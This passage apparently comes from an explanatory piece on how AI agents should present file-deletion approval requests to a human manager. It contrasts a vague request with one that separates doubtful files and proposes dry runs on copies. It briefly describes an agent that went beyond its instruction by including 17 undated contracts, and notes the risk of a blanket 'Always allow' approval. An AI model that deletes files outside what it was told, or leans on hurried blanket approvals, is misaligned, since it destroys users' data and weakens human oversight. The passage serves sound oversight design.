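The command in the poor request doesn't show how many files the folder holds, whether they match the instruction or whether a backup exists. If the manager hurriedly clicked "Always allow", later deletions would also go ahead without confirmation. Denying the request would also prevent the deletion of 1,187 files that should be deleted, which gives the manager a reason to click "allow".

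The better request lists the doubtful files separately, so the manager can reject that part of the action and approve the rest. It also points the manager to the 17 undated contracts, which take a few minutes to read and are where the agent went beyond the instruction. Opening a few files at random would be like rerunning the supplied example in the programming study, because about 99 percent of the files really have expired.

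To write this request, the system has to work out which files to delete before deleting any, and then delete only those. It can do this for a simple delete command. If the agent proposes to run a program whose effects the system cannot list, the system should run it on a copy first and show what changed. If that is impossible, the request should state that the effects are unknown and include buttons to stop the job or pass it to someone who can read the program.
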